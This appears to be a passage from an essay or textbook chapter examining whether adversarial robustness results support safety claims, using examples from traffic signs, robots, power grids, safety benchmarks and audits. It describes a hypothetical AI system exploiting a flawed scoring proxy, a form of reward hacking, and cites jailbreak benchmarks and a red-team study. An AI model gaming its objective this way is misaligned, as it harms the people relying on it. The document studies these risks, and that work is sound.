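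Measures of robustness to attack may not predict real attacks either. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Umeå University, draws on a survey of five years of attacks and defences in computer vision and calls common robustness metrics poor indicators of real-world performance under attack. Robust accuracy, for example, leaves out the cost of an attack, and the thesis reports that attackers can spend pennies to break models that cost several dollars to train.

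Meyers proposes comparing the time a model takes to train with the time it survives under attack, and rejecting designs that give the attacker the advantage. This is a useful addition, but it still has the coverage problem, because survival time also depends on which attacks the tester runs. Meyers says in the thesis that any discussion of robustness has to refer to a particular set of attacks.

Premise 1 is therefore plausible for a train on a known line and weak for a chatbot that accepts any text from anyone.

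### Premise 2: the measured loss is close to the true one

A tester can sometimes show that a stronger attack would barely raise the measured loss. This is possible when certificates prove that the model resists attack on some test inputs and known attacks succeed on nearly all the others, as with the digit classifier that Croce and Hein attacked. Without certificates, a stronger attack may still raise the measured loss.

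When disturbances are accidental, no one is searching for the worst case, so a random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate. But safety often depends on failures too rare to appear in the sample. If a sign classifier makes no mistakes on 10,000 test photographs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a car that reads ten signs a minute would misread one about every five and a half hours. To support an error rate of one in ten million at the same confidence, the tester would need about 30 million photographs without a mistake.

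One way to estimate how often rare accidents happen is to attack the system. Attacks find failures much faster than random sampling does, so far fewer tests are needed. Meyers treats the failure rate under attack as an upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use, and concludes that no known model is safe by international standards.

The bound holds only if the attacker's perturbation set contains the accidents that matter. Fog changes most pixels by far more than 8/255, so a model could withstand every attack within that limit and still fail in fog. Even where the bound holds, it can be far above the rate of accidental failures. For example, the attack on the linear classifier with 100 features flips an answer that random changes of the same size almost never flip. A high failure rate under a strong attack is therefore weak evidence about how often accidents will happen, though a low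 one is reassuring about small random changes.

### Premise 3: the loss reflects harm

In an invented example, three traffic-sign classifiers each label 10,000 foggy photographs. Misreading a stop sign counts as 100 units of harm, and any other error counts as 1.

| Classifier | Misread stop signs | Other errors | Error rate | Average harm per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 190 | 2% | 0.12 |
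| B | 100 | 100 | 2% | 1.01 |
| C | 5 | 295 | 3% | 0.08 |

A and B have the same error rate, but B does over eight times as much harm. C has the highest error rate and does the least harm. A and B can also have the same cross-entropy. If both give the right label a probability of 0.95 whenever they are right and 0.1 whenever they are wrong, each has an average loss of 0.096.

The obvious remedy is to give dangerous errors more weight in the loss. A developer who does so can defend premise 3 quite well if someone can estimate the weights. The weights needn't be exact in this example, since C does less harm than A whenever a misread stop sign is more than 21 times as bad as another error. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned components, likewise says that rough categories such as "mild" and "very severe" are usually enough to decide which hazards to address first.

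However, the harm from an error depends on more than the photograph. Misreading a stop sign beside a school may kill somebody, while the same mistake at an empty crossing does no damage. How much weight an error should get also depends on whom it affects. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that standard detectors recognise pedestrians with light skin significantly better than those with dark skin. An average over all pedestrians would hide this difference even if every missed pedestrian had the same weight.

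Weights based on ordinary accidents assume that situations occur in their usual proportions, but an attacker can choose where errors happen. Someone who wants to cause a crash would alter the stop sign at the busiest junction. A separate limit on dangerous errors is therefore safer than a weighted average, in which many successes in low-risk situations can offset them.

### Premise 4: from the model to the system

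A more robust model should make a system somewhat safer, because it makes fewer mistakes for the rest of the system to deal with. Safety engineers object that this concerns reliability, while safety is a property of the whole system. According to *Safety*, a component is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Accidents can still happen when reliable components interact in unexpected ways, when the engineers have made a wrong assumption, or when someone uses the system outside its intended conditions.

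The chapter uses an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets high can make even a thin-walled tank safer. Similarly, a developer who spends the whole budget on reducing a classifier's error rate may neglect what happens after an error.

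The chapter recommends treating every machine-learned model as an unreliable component. Engineers start by identifying hazards, such as a delivery robot going too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. They then look for causes, design a safeguard for each hazard and collect evidence that the safeguards work. They might deliberately feed wrong predictions into the running system to check that it can handle them. Backup models can be a safeguard, but they help less if they fail on the same inputs as the main model.

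Such a system can still use robustness. The software could check whether slightly blurred copies of a photograph get the same label and switch to a backup if they don't. A rigorous check can take as much computation as several thousand ordinary predictions, which is difficult in a moving car.

Hardening a model can also make the system worse, as happened with a small wheeled robot that follows a person. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, gave it one network to recognise the gestures that start and stop it, and another to steer using 541 distance readings from a laser scanner. They trained the steering network never to choose "forward" when something was less than 20 cm ahead. Their method generalises adversarial training by replacing the small region around each training input with any set of inputs that share a safe answer:

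training loss = ordinary loss + λ × average over the sets of ( max L(x, z) )

Here the maximum is taken over all inputs x in a set, z is the safe answer for that set, and λ sets the weight given to the worst cases. The researchers used interval bounds to compute the maximum, so the trained networks came with guarantees. Level 1 covered cases in which at least three neighbouring laser beams detected an object, level 2 required only one beam to detect it, and level 3 allowed a wider range of readings from the other beams. The researchers then ran each network through seven scenarios, such as steering around a table or along a narrow hallway.

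| Steering network | Accuracy on new readings | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The gesture network followed a similar pattern. It misread two gestures over seven scenarios when trained with attacks that changed each colour value by at most one brightness step, the same number as the ordinary network. When trained with attacks of up to two steps, which people can't see, it misread 18.

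The gesture errors were spread over all the scenarios, while the level 1 and level 2 steering networks failed only when driving forward, close to the situations that the guarantee covered. Lechner and colleagues had predicted this from their theory, because training forces the loss down inside the protected sets and the errors tend to move to inputs just outside them. An average loss would not show that the errors cluster where the robot is about to pass an obstacle.

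The study's title states its conclusion, but its scenarios mainly measured the drawbacks of the training, because nobody attacked the robot in them. The ordinary steering network, which completed all seven scenarios, could be fooled into driving forward with a large object 10 cm in front of the robot, and the guaranteed networks could not. This adversarial training clearly did more harm than good for a robot that nobody attacks, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same is true for a robot with determined attackers.

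A follow-up study, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), tested whether newer methods had changed the result. It covered 456 models trained on three tasks. In one task, networks steered a simulated car, with 400 drives for every combination of model and attack limit. In summer and winter, the seasons in the training data, most ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 drives without leaving the road. No network trained with the larger attack limits drove safely. Adversarial training also made driving worse in autumn and at night, which the networks had not seen in training.

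On gestures, the gap had narrowed. The researchers collected 459 new photographs as a substitute for real use.

| Gesture network | Training | Accuracy on new photographs | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| Small vision transformer | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large vision transformer | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
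| Large vision transformer | Adversarial, limit 8/255, with disturbed weights | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Adversarial training that also disturbed the network's weights improved both figures for the large vision transformer, but the transformer was still about five points less accurate than the best ordinary network. The figures in the last column may be too high, because they come from a different set of photographs and a single gradient-based attack. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the damage to accuracy still outweighs the gains by an order of magnitude. That fits the driving results much better than the gesture results, which suggest that a large enough network can avoid most of the damage on a simple task.

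Industry sometimes deals with premise 4 by setting an acceptance test for the component. *AI Hazard Management* describes how this might work for software that detects high-impedance ground faults in a power grid. These faults can start wildfires, and even specialists find them hard to identify. The network reads voltage and current over time and alerts a human operator, who decides what to do. The team considered attacks extremely unlikely but expected noisy measurements. The procedure has four steps:

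1. Create disturbed data, mainly by simulation.
2. Set the largest tolerable drop in performance from the original data to the disturbed data.
3. If the drop is larger, retrain the network on augmented data or use another remedy.
4. Measure the drop again, and check that performance on the original data hasn't fallen too far.

Schnitzer and colleagues worked through the case in four hours of interviews with the project's lead data scientist and domain expert. They report no threshold or test result, so the case illustrates the procedure without showing that it works.

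A network can also stay within a limit on the drop in accuracy while making more of the errors that matter. Suppose the tester allows a drop of two percentage points and uses 1,000 recordings, 50 of which contain a fault. On the original data, the network misses two faults and raises eight false alarms, so its accuracy is 99%. In noise, it misses 12 faults and still raises eight false alarms. Accuracy falls to 98%, which is within the limit, but the share of missed faults rises from 4% to 24%. The human operator can correct a false alarm but never hears about a missed fault, so a test designed for the whole system would set a separate limit on missed faults.

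In the train case, Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds for a single component can create false confidence, because it may be unclear how that component affects the system's safety. They want experts to discuss and document what each result means for the train. Tests of the complete system provide more direct evidence. *Safety* points out that the US Food and Drug Administration requires new medical devices to have a clinical trial of the whole product and proof of sound engineering, as well as evidence of the model's reliability.

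### Premise 5: the result lasts

Unlike brakes, which wear out, a model whose parameters don't change will usually give the same output for the same input ten years later, so its test result on a fixed task may remain valid for a long time.

A low loss may not last, because the inputs change. In the power-grid case, temperature and humidity affect the measurements, so a network that works in one region may do worse in another, and climate change could gradually make it worse everywhere. Developers also replace models, and one minor update to Anthropic's Fable 5 roughly tripled its failure rate in a red-team study. A new attack can also suddenly make an old robust accuracy figure wrong, even if the model and its surroundings haven't changed.

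The usual response is to monitor the system regularly. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest comparing a sample of current inputs with the training data at fixed intervals and retraining the network if they differ significantly. This can detect data drift, a change in the inputs, but it can miss concept drift, a change in the right answer for the same input. For example, if a road authority gives an existing sign a new meaning, photographs of the sign look the same as before, so comparing inputs doesn't reveal the change. To detect it, someone has to label new examples and measure the loss again.

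### More than general capability?

Even if all five premises hold, the hardening technique may not deserve the credit. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes of most kinds, so its robustness score may rise without any work on robustness. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this happens with benchmarks that developers present as measures of safety. Their title is their name for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. For language models, the method has three steps:

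1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning.
2. Find the weighted sum of these scores that varies most between models. This single capability score accounts for about 71% of the variation.
3. Rank the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The capability score for image classifiers was their accuracy on ImageNet, and correlations below 0.4 counted as low. The average correlation between two capability tests was about 0.68.

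| Robustness benchmark | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and other altered text | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Words altered by stronger attacks | 0.46 |
| Human jailbreaks | 1,405 prompt templates written by people | −0.31 |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another model writes and refines | −0.43 |
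| GCG | Text chosen with the help of gradients | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 0.98 |
| PGD on ImageNet | Altered pixels within 8/255 | −0.42 |

ImageNet-A, the benchmark with the highest correlation with capability, ranks image classifiers almost exactly as ordinary accuracy does. AdvGLUE also adds little information, since scores on the ordinary questions it alters already have a correlation of 0.62 with capability. Jailbreaks and PGD attacks measure something other than capability, and more capable models tended to do slightly worse on them. The PGD figure comes from 63 adversarially trained networks, so it may partly reflect the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

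A safety improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If a better classifier misreads fewer difficult photographs, its users are better off, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues care about where researchers spend their effort, and argue that a weakness that disappears as models grow needs less specialised work. They also point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Their scores may understate the models' weaknesses, because they used fixed jailbreaks rather than adaptive ones.

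Later measurements suggest that the effect of model size also depends on the attack. When Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 models, the larger models resisted a gradient search better than the smaller ones but were hardly any better at resisting ready-made templates.

Correlations between models also can't show how a technique affects a particular model. That requires comparing the model with an untreated one of the same design. For corruptions, the relative corruption error helps separate robustness from general accuracy, but Ren and colleagues report that later research on corruptions drifted back to scores that track capability more closely.

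Greater capability can raise both robustness scores and risk. Capability had correlations of between −0.81 and −0.88 with scores on tests of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, where a higher score means less knowledge and so counts as safer. A developer who trains a larger model could therefore truthfully report better results on ANLI even though the model had also become more useful to criminals.

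### Objectives that a system might exploit

Low average loss would be especially misleading for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what developers want, such as a model that scores plans. Developers often use proxies to train or direct AI systems, and a system that searches for high scores will also find plans that score well only because the proxy is wrong.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes a questionnaire for judging whether research reduces existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They apply it to the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues and argue that the method could eventually make proxies harder to exploit. If a powerful AI system were pursuing a proxy with an exploitable flaw, the results could be catastrophic. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare such a system to an attacker with full access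 to the proxy.

An invented example shows why the worst case matters. A scoring model rates 1,000 plans. For 999 of them, the true value is between 0 and 5 and the score is off by 0.1. The last plan is harmful and has a true value of −1, but its score is 9, an error of 10. The average error is about 0.11, and a tester who checks 100 plans at random has a 90% chance of missing the harmful one. But a system that picks the plan with the highest score will always choose the harmful one.

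Adversarial training would search for such plans, correct their scores and retrain the model. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that the distance limits used for images may not be relevant to proxies. They expect that the method could still work with a suitable measure of distance, but nobody has one for plans or text. Someone would also have to recognise the harmful plans it found, which may be hard if the plans are complicated. They add that adversarial training lowers accuracy and takes more computing time, so most developers of image classifiers don't use it, and competition could discourage its use elsewhere too.

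The argument gives a good reason to study robust objectives. It is not evidence that present methods produce them. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines", so that 90% success counts as one nine and 99.99% as four:

nines = −log₁₀(1 − probability of success)

On this scale, the record CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy of 73.7% is about 0.6 nines. Society can accept occasional failures from most machines, but even one existential failure would be permanent. Both researchers later worked on *Safetywashing*, which counts the need for robust proxies among "dubious" intuitive arguments and calls for measurements instead. The low correlation between capability and robustness to PGD supports one of their claims, that general progress will not necessarily solve the problem.

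### Auditing a robustness claim

An auditor can use the five premises as a checklist, but how much they can check depends on their access to the system. An auditor who can only query the model may be able to measure its errors but will struggle to rule out gradient masking (premise 2), which is easier with access to the parameters. To check premises 1 and 5, the auditor also needs documents, data and records of how the system has changed since the test.

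In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published a set of requirements for such audits. They searched 2,890 records, derived 43 requirements from the 74 papers they kept, and asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. The practitioners agreed in about 81% of the 5,504 ratings, and the researchers classed 41 requirements as strongly supported and the other two as supported. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on components and suppliers outside the developer's control, which they did not get to rate.

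This is decent evidence that practitioners consider the requirements relevant. It doesn't show that an audit based on them would catch a bad robustness claim, because nobody has tested them in real audits. People may also readily agree with a requirement that sounds sensible when they don't have to do the work of meeting it.

The study treats an audit as a judgement on whether the evidence is adequate for a specific claim, along with the limits of that judgement. The example below applies this to an airport shuttle, using invented figures. If the approaches are independent, one failure in 600 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.8% at 95% confidence.

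| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| System | The shuttle with camera model 2, sign classifier version 4 and braking software version 3, on its fixed route at up to 15 km/h |
| Behaviour | The shuttle stops before the line at every stop sign |
| Disturbance | Natural fog in daylight, with visibility between 50 and 200 metres |
| Acceptance criterion | The shuttle fails to stop before the line on fewer than 1% of approaches |
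| Evidence from the system | One failure in 600 approaches on 30 foggy days; the shuttle stopped one metre past the line |
| Evidence from the model | The classifier misreads 2% of stop signs in new photographs of real fog; the same network without fog training misreads 6% |
| Weakness of the evidence | Approaches on the same day share the same fog, so they are not fully independent and the true limit is higher than 0.8% |
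| Outside the claim | Night, snow, dirt on the lens, stickers and other attacks, hardware faults, pedestrians |
| When the claim lapses | After 12 months, or earlier if anyone changes the camera, the software, the route or the signs |
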